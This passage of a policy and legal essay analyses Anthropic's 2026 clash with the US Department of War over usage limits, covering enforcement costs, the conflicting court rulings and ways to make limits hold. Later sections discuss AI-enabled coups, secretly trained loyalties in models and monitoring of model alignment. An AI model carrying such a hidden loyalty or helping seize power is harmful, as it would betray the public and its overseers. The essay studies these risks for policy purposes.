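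A simple model helps to explain why a provider might hesitate to enforce its rules against a government. Let *C* be the value of the contract it would lose, *q* the probability that the government retaliates, and *R* the cost of that retaliation. Then:

Expected cost = *C* + *q* × *R*

In this example, *C* is $200 million, the maximum value of Anthropic's agreement with the department. *R* is $2 billion, a low reading of "multiple billions" used only as an illustration.

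| Chance of retaliation | Contract lost | Expected cost of retaliation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| 5% | $200 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| 25% | $200 million | $500 million | $700 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $1 billion | $1.2 billion |

A 10% chance of retaliation doubles the expected cost of enforcement. In general, the expected cost doubles when the probability of retaliation, *q*, equals the cost of losing the contract, *C*, divided by the cost of retaliation, *R*. If retaliation would cost $5 billion, a 4% chance is enough. A government can therefore discourage providers without punishing them often. Even if it retaliated against only one in ten, each provider's expected cost of enforcement would be twice the cost of losing the contract.

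Anthropic's experience probably raised other providers' estimates of *q*. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic had only declined to change a term, and a provider that cut off an agency in the middle of an operation would give officials more reason for anger. But the court concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. If that is right, a provider that enforces a rule quietly may run a smaller risk, but it would have to give up public disclosure, one of the few steps it can take when it cannot switch the model off.

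These figures are rough. The $200 million is a maximum over two years, while Anthropic's estimate of its losses is for 2026 alone, and both are revenue, not profit. They may also overlap, since the "multiple billions" seem to include business with the department. If the $2 billion includes the $200 million contract, the total at a 10% risk is $380 million instead of $400 million. Enforcement can also cost less than the whole contract, as when Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit but kept most of its business with the ministry.

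*R* also depends on the courts. A quick injunction reduces it, as one did for Anthropic in March. A small company might not survive until the injunction, so the expected cost understates the danger to it. If a company has annual revenue of $300 million, a 10% chance of losing all of it is an expected loss of $30 million a year, but no owner would regard that risk as equivalent to a certain loss of $30 million a year.

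The model also leaves out what a provider gains by keeping its word. Some customers may prefer a company that has stood by its rules, and employees who joined because of those rules may be more likely to stay. If, to use invented numbers, enforcing a rule brought in $150 million of new business and saved $100 million on replacing researchers, the net cost at a 10% risk of retaliation would fall from $400 million to $150 million. Anthropic clearly gave weight to something like this, since it told the court that dropping its restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

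If a provider gives way, the next agency will ask for the same concession. The formula leaves out the people a rule protects. If an agency uses a model to profile 3,000 protesters, the provider's accounts show only the fee. A provider that considered only *C*, *q* and *R* would never enforce a rule against a government, since doing nothing always costs less.

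## What the courts have decided

The courts partly determine how far a government can penalize a provider for refusing its terms. Two federal courts ruled on the measures against Anthropic in 2026 and reached opposite results. In August, a district judge in California struck down the designation under Section 3252, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under FASCSA, so the Department of War may still keep Claude out of its supply chain.

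### Why there were two cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the two designations have to be challenged in different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under FASCSA can seek review only in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice. Section 3252 has no equivalent rule, so Anthropic could challenge that designation in a district court, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. It filed both cases on 9 March.

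The two statutes define a supply chain risk in similar words, but the differences turned out to matter a great deal.

| | Section 3252 (passed in 2010) | FASCSA (passed in 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
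| What they might do it to | A national security system | Technology that an agency buys |
| With what result | They surveil, deny, disrupt or degrade the system's function or use | They surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate the product's function or use |
| Who may exclude a supplier | The Department of War | The head of any executive agency |

Suppose a company sells mapping software to the army and openly designs it not to plot a strike on a hospital. The company is a "person" and has arguably manipulated the product to deny one of its uses, though few people would call the company an adversary or the feature sabotage.

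Anthropic asked both courts for emergency protection. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the Section 3252 designation and both orders while she considered the case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges called the questions "novel and difficult" and accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm".

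The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did not want to force the department to keep dealing with a vendor it did not want. Anthropic had pointed out that the department was insisting on using Claude for up to six more months. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly, and Anthropic spent the summer with one designation suspended and the other in force.

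In the April order, the judges also hinted at how the case would end. They attributed the "impetus for the determination" to Anthropic's refusal rather than its public statements, according to the text reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

### Judge Lin's ruling on retaliation

Lin decided the California case on 27 August by summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when the parties do not dispute the important facts. Her central finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company that claims retaliation has to prove three things:

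1. It did something the Constitution protects.
2. The government's response would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

On the first point, the government argued that Anthropic had only turned down a contract term, which was not speech. Lin disagreed. Amodei had explained Anthropic's limits to Hegseth and then to the public, and she considered the proper limits on government use of AI a matter of public concern. She relied partly on *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court found that a public-sector union's contract negotiations can raise such matters. The government did not contest the second point.

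The officials' words were strong evidence of the third. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote that it "opted to publicly spat" with the department. They also announced the punishment on social media before anyone had written the findings the statute requires. Lin thought this made little sense except as a way to make a public example of the company.

The government could still have won by showing that it would have, and not merely could have, done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this defence for two reasons. First, the department had worked under the same two restrictions for two years while praising Claude and clearing Anthropic for classified work. Second, its lawyers now said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting "all lawful uses" on 27 February would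 not have removed the danger, so the refusal could not explain the designation.

Lin's second reason is clever but a little hasty. The department might have thought the refusal showed how far Anthropic would go to put its own judgement first, and that this made secret tampering more likely. Lin answered that nothing in the record explained the leap from openly refusing a term to poisoning a model.

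Courts usually give the government more freedom to penalise speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. A city can sometimes dismiss a spokesman who attacks its policies, although it could not fine a resident for the same remarks. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because a dissatisfied customer ends a contract but does not forbid other companies to trade with the supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test more lenient to the government. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

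Lin also said the case differed from a 2026 case in which federal employees' unions had challenged an executive order. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, found that hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points did not prove retaliation, because the order itself contained none and had a legitimate basis in national security. A future administration could therefore make a similar measure much harder to challenge by keeping hostile remarks out of the official documents.

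### Notice, sabotage and the ban on unrelated business

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger that protection. In 1971, the Supreme Court applied the protection to a law that let officials post the names of "excessive drinkers" and bar anyone from selling them alcohol, because the law combined public disgrace with a legal penalty. Lin thought Anthropic was in a similar position because the government had labelled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

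Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin thought that with earlier notice, the company could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it could switch off a deployed model. She found no emergency that justified skipping notice. The department decides when to install a new version of Claude, so a possible defect in a future version gave it no reason to hurry.

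The designation also failed under Section 3252. Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictions gave the company "an operational veto", which "triggers the legal definition" of a supply chain risk. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks. Congress had passed it for fear that suppliers around the world might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems, and the department's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its position openly, and in Lin's view a vendor does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

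Lin also found procedural failures. The Secretary has to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth discussed no alternatives in the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Lin concluded from the haste, the missing steps and the changing explanations that the official reasons were probably a pretext.

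Hegseth's post banning "any commercial activity" between Anthropic and military contractors was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban and argued that Hegseth could not have meant it, because he had no such power. But he had never withdrawn the post, and law firms had warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Lin noted that the department could have enforced the ban quietly by giving no more work to companies that ignored it.

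Anthropic lost on some points. Lin ruled for the five agencies that had taken only interim steps. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no constitutional authority to order agencies to stop using a supplier, finding that the company had not supported it well enough. His directive was unlawful because it was retaliatory and issued without notice. The same order might survive in court if a president gave it for a better reason and followed a proper procedure.

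Under the ruling, the Pentagon does not have to buy anything from Anthropic and may lawfully end its contracts and move to a rival. Lin pointed out that it could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement, with Anthropic's help. Ordinary procurement rules also provide ways to deal with a risky subcontractor.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court ruled two to one on 25 September that the department could exclude Anthropic under FASCSA. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was the kind of national security risk the statute covers.

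Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought them irrelevant. On this reading, the maker of the mapping software would be a supply chain risk if an agency head chose to treat it as one.

The history of the two statutes supports the majority. Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in 2010, then "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, and courts usually assume that a change in wording is meant to change the meaning. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition.

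Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with a model it had already delivered. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That fairly describes the department's needs, since a model from 2026 will be of limited use to it in 2028.

But the argument does not quite fit the dispute. Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms, which do not change how a model works. For the restrictions to deny the department a function, Anthropic would have to train them into a later version. Michael connected the contract terms to a possible loss of function by combining three facts: the refusal, Anthropic's ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights, and the executive's question to a contractor about a military operation. He wrote that the question raised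 "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

The majority also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic completely instead of looking for a milder measure. A milder measure might have kept Claude out of targeting systems but let a contractor use it to draft maintenance manuals. Katsas wrote that Hegseth was entitled to "a clean break", without the delay and expense of examining every use by every contractor.

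FASCSA normally requires an agency to notify a supplier and consider its reply before excluding it. The department skipped both steps, claiming urgency. It sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority therefore thought that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, and held that any error was harmless. They also rejected the constitutional claim about notice, holding that the need to act quickly allowed the department to hear Anthropic afterwards.

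The harmless-error argument is weaker than it looks, because Hegseth's refusal to change his mind in June is poor evidence of what he would have done in February, before he had committed himself. By June he had publicly called his decision "final" and was defending it in two courts.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the department had excluded the company for refusing "to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for that advocacy.

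### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had made her view fairly clear at the hearing in May. Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, reported that both sides faced hard questions, but that Henderson described the department's conduct as a "spectacular overreach".

In her dissent, she took "manipulate" to mean an intentionally subversive and deceptive act, because the same list includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the words before it. For example, a law against "forging, defacing or otherwise altering" a will would not normally apply to a solicitor who openly amends it for a client, even though the solicitor has altered it.

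On this reading, the statute clearly does not cover Anthropic's conduct. A saboteur has to hide the attack, because it fails if the victim knows about it. Anthropic put its restrictions in a contract, explained them in emails for three months and offered to help the department replace it. Calling that manipulation would extend the word to nearly every supplier that sets a condition on how customers use its product.

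Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Every AI developer trains its models to do some things and decline others, so under the majority's test no rival could show that it falls outside the definition. It would have to stay in the Secretary's favour to avoid designation. The government could therefore use a statute about tampering as a bargaining tool that no private customer has.

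She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Her dissent is the clearest judicial defence so far of a provider enforcing its usage policy against the US government, but it is not binding.

The majority's best reply is that a unit that loses a capability mid-battle suffers the same harm whatever the supplier's motive. Under Henderson's reading, the department could still refuse to buy a product whose limits it dislikes, and it could write contracts that keep the product out of its contractors' work. But it could not call the supplier a national security risk on the grounds that the two had failed to agree.

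### Where the two courts disagree

Some of the differences between the rulings come from the statutes. Others are real disagreements about what happened or what the Constitution requires.

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Why the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because it was not an adversary planning sabotage | Yes, because it can manipulate Claude | Different definitions |
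| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term | Different views of causation |
| Could the department skip advance notice? | No, nothing was urgent | Yes, it had to move quickly | Different views of the facts |
| Could it reject milder measures? | Not without explaining why | Yes, it could make a clean break | Mostly different degrees of deference |
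| Do future versions justify exclusion? | The department tests them and decides when to install them | The department will need them and Anthropic trains them | Different weight on the same facts |

The disagreement over causation is narrower than it first appears. Lin judged three measures together, including a government-wide ban and a boycott that went far beyond any contract, while the D.C. Circuit judged only the FASCSA exclusion. The two courts also seem to have had different speech in mind. Katsas contrasted the refusal with Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation", which the company had expressed for years without being punished. Lin was concerned with Anthropic's public account of the contract dispute. The department could have tolerated Anthropic's views on regulation and still objected to that account.

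The timing cannot settle the question, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the department in the same public statement. Hegseth's threat on 24 February supports the majority's view, since he told Anthropic that it could avoid designation by accepting the term and did not ask it to stop talking. The breadth of the measures supports Lin's view, as does Michael's memorandum, which lists Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the reasons for the higher risk. Both courts would be partly right if, as seems probable, the refusal led to some form of exclusion and anger at the publicity made officials go so much further than they needed to.

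The D.C. Circuit's ruling on notice is in tension with one of its recent decisions. On 18 August it held that the government should have notified Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before putting it on a list of Chinese military companies. To skip notice in such cases, the government has to show a particular need for urgency. Lin relied on *Hesai* nine days later. It is difficult to see why the department had less time to notify Anthropic, an American company whose model it intended to keep using for up to six months.

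### The appeals

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth denied it the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's decision.

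Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians. Anthropic lost the September ruling despite already having plenty of such support, including from 149 former judges and from employees of OpenAI and Google.

The full court rehears few cases, and a majority of its active judges must agree to do so. Morse predicted that it would rehear this one because, in three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. If the court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally set aside the September judgment, but Anthropic's exclusion will continue unless the court also suspends it.

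In April, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit. In August, that appeal was on hold at both sides' request, pending a ruling from the D.C. Circuit. Lin's final decision has since replaced the preliminary one, so the government would have to get the final decision overturned as well. Anthropic's petition was still pending in late November, and neither appeals court was known to have ruled by early December 2026. Lin's order therefore still protects Anthropic from the Section 3252 designation and the two directives, while the FASCSA exclusion remains in force. Bot Mutiny cites WIRED's prediction of years of appeals over both rulings.

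### What a provider can now do

A provider that deals with the US government has some protection under these rulings, but not much of it concerns the contract itself.

| If the provider... | The government may | The government may not |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a term | Buy elsewhere, and perhaps exclude the provider under FASCSA | Use Section 3252 for the refusal alone, or ban contractors' unrelated business with the provider |
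| Criticises the government publicly | Criticise it in return | Punish it for the criticism |
| Asks how an agency uses its model | Count the question as a reason for distrust | Treat the question alone as evidence of planned sabotage under Section 3252 |

**Refusing a contract term** is lawful, but nobody can force the government to buy from a provider that refuses one. The provider should expect to lose at least the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it may also be dropped from other companies' products, because the exclusion bars contractors from using Anthropic on the department's work. A contractor that uses Claude to write software for the department has to replace it for that work but can still use it for commercial customers.

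**Public criticism** has stronger protection, because both courts agreed that the First Amendment covers speech about AI safety. But a provider that refuses a term and criticises the government in the same week will have to prove which of the two provoked the government's response. Anthropic could prove this in California largely because Trump and Hegseth had posted their reasons online. A provider would have much less evidence if officials wrote only "the company declined an essential term".

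A provider that refuses privately may annoy officials less, but it is no safer in law. If officials exclude it under FASCSA, it will find it harder to argue that they were punishing its speech.

The FASCSA ruling matters well beyond the Pentagon, because the head of any executive agency can use the statute. The trade association CCIA complained that the decision adds to contractors' uncertainty. A contractor cannot easily predict which of its suppliers will disagree with an agency next, so it may choose models from providers that accept "all lawful uses", even for work that other providers' restrictions would not affect.

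Neither court has ruled on a provider that cuts off an agency for breaking its usage policy. Suppose a federal agency uses a model in the provider's cloud to profile protesters, in breach of its contract, and the provider suspends its access. The provider has then changed how a product operates and denied the agency its use. That seems to fit the majority's definition better than anything Anthropic did, since Anthropic never withdrew Claude from anyone at the department. The provider could answer that the agency had agreed in the contract that it could be suspended, and that using an agreed right is not manipulation. Henderson would probably accept that answer, but the majority's reasoning gives a provider little assurance that other judges would.

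## Who should set the limits, and what could make them hold

The two courts ruled on what officials may do to a company that refuses their terms. Neither had to decide whether a company should limit a government's use of AI. Someone could dislike everything the Department of War did to Anthropic and still think the company should not set such limits, because nobody elected it.

### The argument for elected governments

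The argument has three premises:

1. People whom voters can remove should decide how the state fights wars and polices its citizens.
2. Laws passed by elected legislators already limit what those people may do.
3. Officials will obey these laws, or courts and voters will correct them.

If all three are true, a provider's own limits are redundant when they ban something already illegal and illegitimate when they ban something legal, since that overrides a choice the public's representatives made.

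The Trump administration and the America First Policy Institute are the argument's strongest advocates. O'Neill (2026), the institute's chief legal affairs officer, said in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that operational control in national defence "can't rest with a private permission structure". O'Neill wants constitutionally accountable officials to make decisions about war without a supplier using its contract as leverage.

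People who oppose this administration can make the same argument. If Congress paid the tax authority to look for evasion by billionaires, and every leading provider forbade using its models to search a person's financial records, a few very rich companies would have blocked a programme that voters chose. Karpf (2026) raised a related worry from outside the administration in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to a September essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself, and wanted society to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

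### A seller may decline

One reply to the first premise is that refusing to sell something is not the same as governing. Anthropic's terms stopped the department only from using Claude to watch Americans or build autonomous weapons, and the department could buy or build another model for those purposes.

The government, as a buyer, is equally free to refuse a contract. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that supported Anthropic in court, accepted that officials may choose not to contract with a company that cannot meet their terms. The America First Policy Institute concedes that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business", but objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

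The two sides therefore disagree mainly about a supplier that the government already depends on. That dependence can be deep. TechNet, which also supported Anthropic, told the D.C. Circuit that contractors use Claude to write code throughout their products, that they often cannot tell which lines it wrote, and that they cannot cleanly remove them. A supplier in this position could do serious damage by suddenly tightening its terms.

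But this is a better argument for a notice period than for having no terms. A contract could stop the provider from adding restrictions or withdrawing the model for, say, 12 months, while leaving the original restrictions in place. The department can also buy from more suppliers, and has done so. In May, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

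One can accept the government's authority and still object to how it treated Anthropic. In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Hwang and Roland (2026) agreed that Congress gave the department substantial power over supply chain risks, but still asked the court to suspend the designation.

This reply is weaker when there are few providers. If all the leading ones refuse the same use, the effect is close to a ban that no legislature voted for.

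### The law may be out of date

The second premise is that the law covers what AI makes possible. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) disputed this in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for some data that communications companies hold, but it does not cover data brokers.

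The department's own rules do little to fill this gap. A 2016 manual lets staff intentionally collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe they need it for a departmental function. The manual counts anything the public can buy as publicly available. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of a phone's location records, but the Defense Intelligence Agency has called that decision "narrow" and says the ruling does not address purchases.

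Legislators are also slow. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre.

A defender of the government could answer that Congress has already considered the problem. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never voted on it. If legislators considered a practice and left it legal, a company that forbids it is overruling them rather than waiting for them to catch up. This objection has some merit, although a vote in 2024 is weak evidence of what legislators would think of the models available in 2026.

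Companies do not reliably fill gaps in the law either. The ACLU and CDT cited a report that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its tools on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages to people abroad. Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) describes a brief supporting neither side, in which four groups argued that Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous warfare does not address the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous systems. Many of those civilians live in other countries and cannot vote in US elections or influence Anthropic's contracts.

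A provider's limit is therefore easiest to defend as a temporary measure. It can protect people while the law is unclear, but the provider should give way if Congress debates the specific use and clearly permits it. The provider could still decline to sell for that purpose, like any seller, but it could no longer justify its refusal by saying the law was unclear.

### Executives may break the law

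The third premise is that officials obey the law or face correction. ACLU and CDT described a programme in which correction took nearly a decade. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Officials secretly read "relevant" to cover records of almost every phone call made to, from or within the United States. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the statute did not authorise it.

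If the National Security Agency had used a language model on those records in 2010 under an "all lawful uses" clause, its lawyers would have said the contract allowed it. A ban on mass surveillance would have made that use a breach of contract, but the provider could have acted only if someone had told it about the classified programme.

Courts often cannot help sooner. According to the brief, when people sue over surveillance, the government invariably disputes whether they can show that it watched them and, if they can, argues that the case would expose state secrets. The ACLU and CDT have brought such cases themselves and have an obvious interest in this account, but secret legal opinions and failed lawsuits are a matter of record.

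A leader might also use AI to escape correction altogether. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police officers and civil servants. These people can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If AI systems did their work, a leader would need far fewer people.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person in an illegal operation has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If an AI model replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. Real people influence one another, so the first figure is far too low, but this protection clearly depends on the operation needing many people.

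Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could give military and government work to AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into a model that other people rely on. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack or build weapons that nobody else can match.

Davidson and colleagues' argument rests on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, since nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup. It applies to companies as much as to presidents. The chief executive of an AI company may have the earliest access to its best model and the best opportunity to plant a secret loyalty in it. If they are right, neither a head of government nor a chief executive should have sole power to set or remove a limit.

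### Five ways to make a limit hold

Reformers could try to protect limits on government use of AI in several ways, but each needs someone's agreement and leaves the government some way out.

| Proposal | Who must agree? | What does it bind? | Who could verify it? | How could a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statute | Congress, and normally the president | Agencies, whichever model they use | Courts, inspectors general and congressional committees | Repeal it, or interpret it narrowly in secret |
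| Common terms across providers | Nearly all leading providers | Agencies that buy from them | Each provider, where it can see the use | Find one willing supplier, or punish the first to refuse |
| Published exceptions and suspensions | The provider, and the agency if the contract is confidential | The provider's reporting | Anyone, though only an auditor could tell if the list is complete | Classify the information |
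| Independent auditors | The provider, and the agency for classified systems | Nothing directly | The auditor | Withhold access or a security clearance |
| Limits trained into models | The provider | The model's behaviour | Testers with access to the model | Mislead the model, retrain a copy or buy another |

**A statute** is the only one of these that binds the agency itself. If Congress banned agencies from using AI to profile Americans with data they had bought, the ban would apply whether an agency used Claude, ChatGPT or a model it had downloaded. It would also answer most of the democratic objection, because elected legislators would have written it.

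Some useful provisions would be fairly modest. The department's directive on autonomous weapons is departmental policy, so a secretary can rewrite it. If Congress put the directive's main requirements into the annual defence authorisation act, a later secretary could not remove them without Congress. Congress already uses these acts to shape how the department buys technology. In the act for the 2026 fiscal year, as TechNet pointed out, it told the department to make more use of commercial products.

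But Section 215 was a statute too, and officials got around it by redefining a word. A new law would need terms that are hard to reinterpret, such as a ban on any warrantless search of bought data using an American's name, address or device. Someone would also have to be able to detect breaches, so Congress could require agencies to log these searches and let an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, read the logs. Even this protection is incomplete, because Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

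**Common terms** would stop a government from replacing a provider that refuses with one that agrees. Without them, a government with eight suppliers needs only one willing company. If each supplier had an 80% chance of refusing a particular term, independently of the rest, the government would still find a willing one about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8^8). OpenAI tried to avoid this competition between suppliers over terms by asking the department to offer every company the same ones, but the department had no obligation to agree.

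Providers could also coordinate, but this may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Each company may choose its own terms, even if they match a rival's, but an agreement between companies to set those terms could be illegal. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more. Unlike those lawyers, AI companies would not be asking for money, but good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

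Rival companies would therefore take a legal risk if they met privately and agreed what to refuse the Pentagon, even if they all sincerely wanted to prevent mass surveillance. There are safer ways to get similar terms. The companies could lobby together for a new statute, which antitrust law generally protects. Or an independent body could publish a model clause, which each provider could adopt or ignore without consulting the others.

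**Publishing exceptions and suspensions** needs the least cooperation. Every quarter, a provider could report how many government customers have exceptions, which rules those exceptions relax, and how many customers it has warned or suspended. For example, it might report that three agencies may use its model for offensive cyber operations and none may use it to track people without their consent. The public learned only because of the lawsuit that the Department of War's terms permitted offensive cyber operations.

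Disclosure of this kind lets legislators and journalists ask better questions and makes quiet concessions more embarrassing for the provider, but it does not stop an agency from doing anything. The main risk is that an agency could insist on secrecy as a condition of the sale, or classify the contract. A provider could commit in advance to publishing totals without names, and to stating when a customer has barred it from including a contract. It would need to do this for every government customer, so that publishing a suspension looked like routine reporting rather than an attack on one agency.

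### Auditors and the White House accord

Independent auditors could check both the published totals and the provider's enforcement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, already calls for outside auditors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
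2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees this work.

The controls are supposed to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems without their developers intending it. None of them explicitly deals with how a government uses a model. A company could pass an audit of every commitment Mascellino lists while a government customer was using its model to profile protesters.

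The accord might cover some government use indirectly, because the controls apply to deployment and a company could count enforcement of its usage policy among them. An auditor would then ask whether the controls work on a government's systems. For Claude Gov, Anthropic would have to say that it cannot tell. Publishing that answer in the audit would still be useful, because customers and legislators would know which part of the usage policy nobody was checking.

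The commitments are also voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called them "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mascellino reported that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those standards could extend audits to government deployments, if agencies allow it.

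A company's auditor cannot enter a classified network without the government's permission, and a department that disliked the findings could let the auditor's clearance lapse. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would be harder to remove because it does not answer to the president. It could examine a sample of prompts and tell the relevant committees how many broke the contract. The provider would not need to see the prompts, which would address the department's objection to a company monitoring its work.

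### What a model can refuse

A limit trained into a model applies on any network, so enforcing it doesn't require access to that network. In a brief led by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026), groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute argue that the First Amendment protects these design choices. They compare Claude to other expressive products and describe it as a system that "talks, explains, summarizes, argues, and refuses". If they are right, the government would struggle to justify an order to make Claude refuse less, though it could still buy a different model.

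Trained limits work best when the request itself reveals the abuse. A model can probably recognise an instruction to forge election results or to draft orders for arresting the members of a supreme court. It is much less likely to recognise illegal surveillance, because a user can lie about whose data it is. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups. Training suits this case because a coup usually involves some obviously abusive steps.

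A limit trained into a model also has weak democratic legitimacy, because the provider can add it alone and a customer may not notice. The same technique could create the secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear. A provider could partly answer this objection by publishing what it trains its models to refuse and letting outsiders test for anything undisclosed. The Department of War would then know before buying a model that the model would refuse to help overturn an election, and an official who objected to that limit would have to explain why.

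### When the buyer can also block the product

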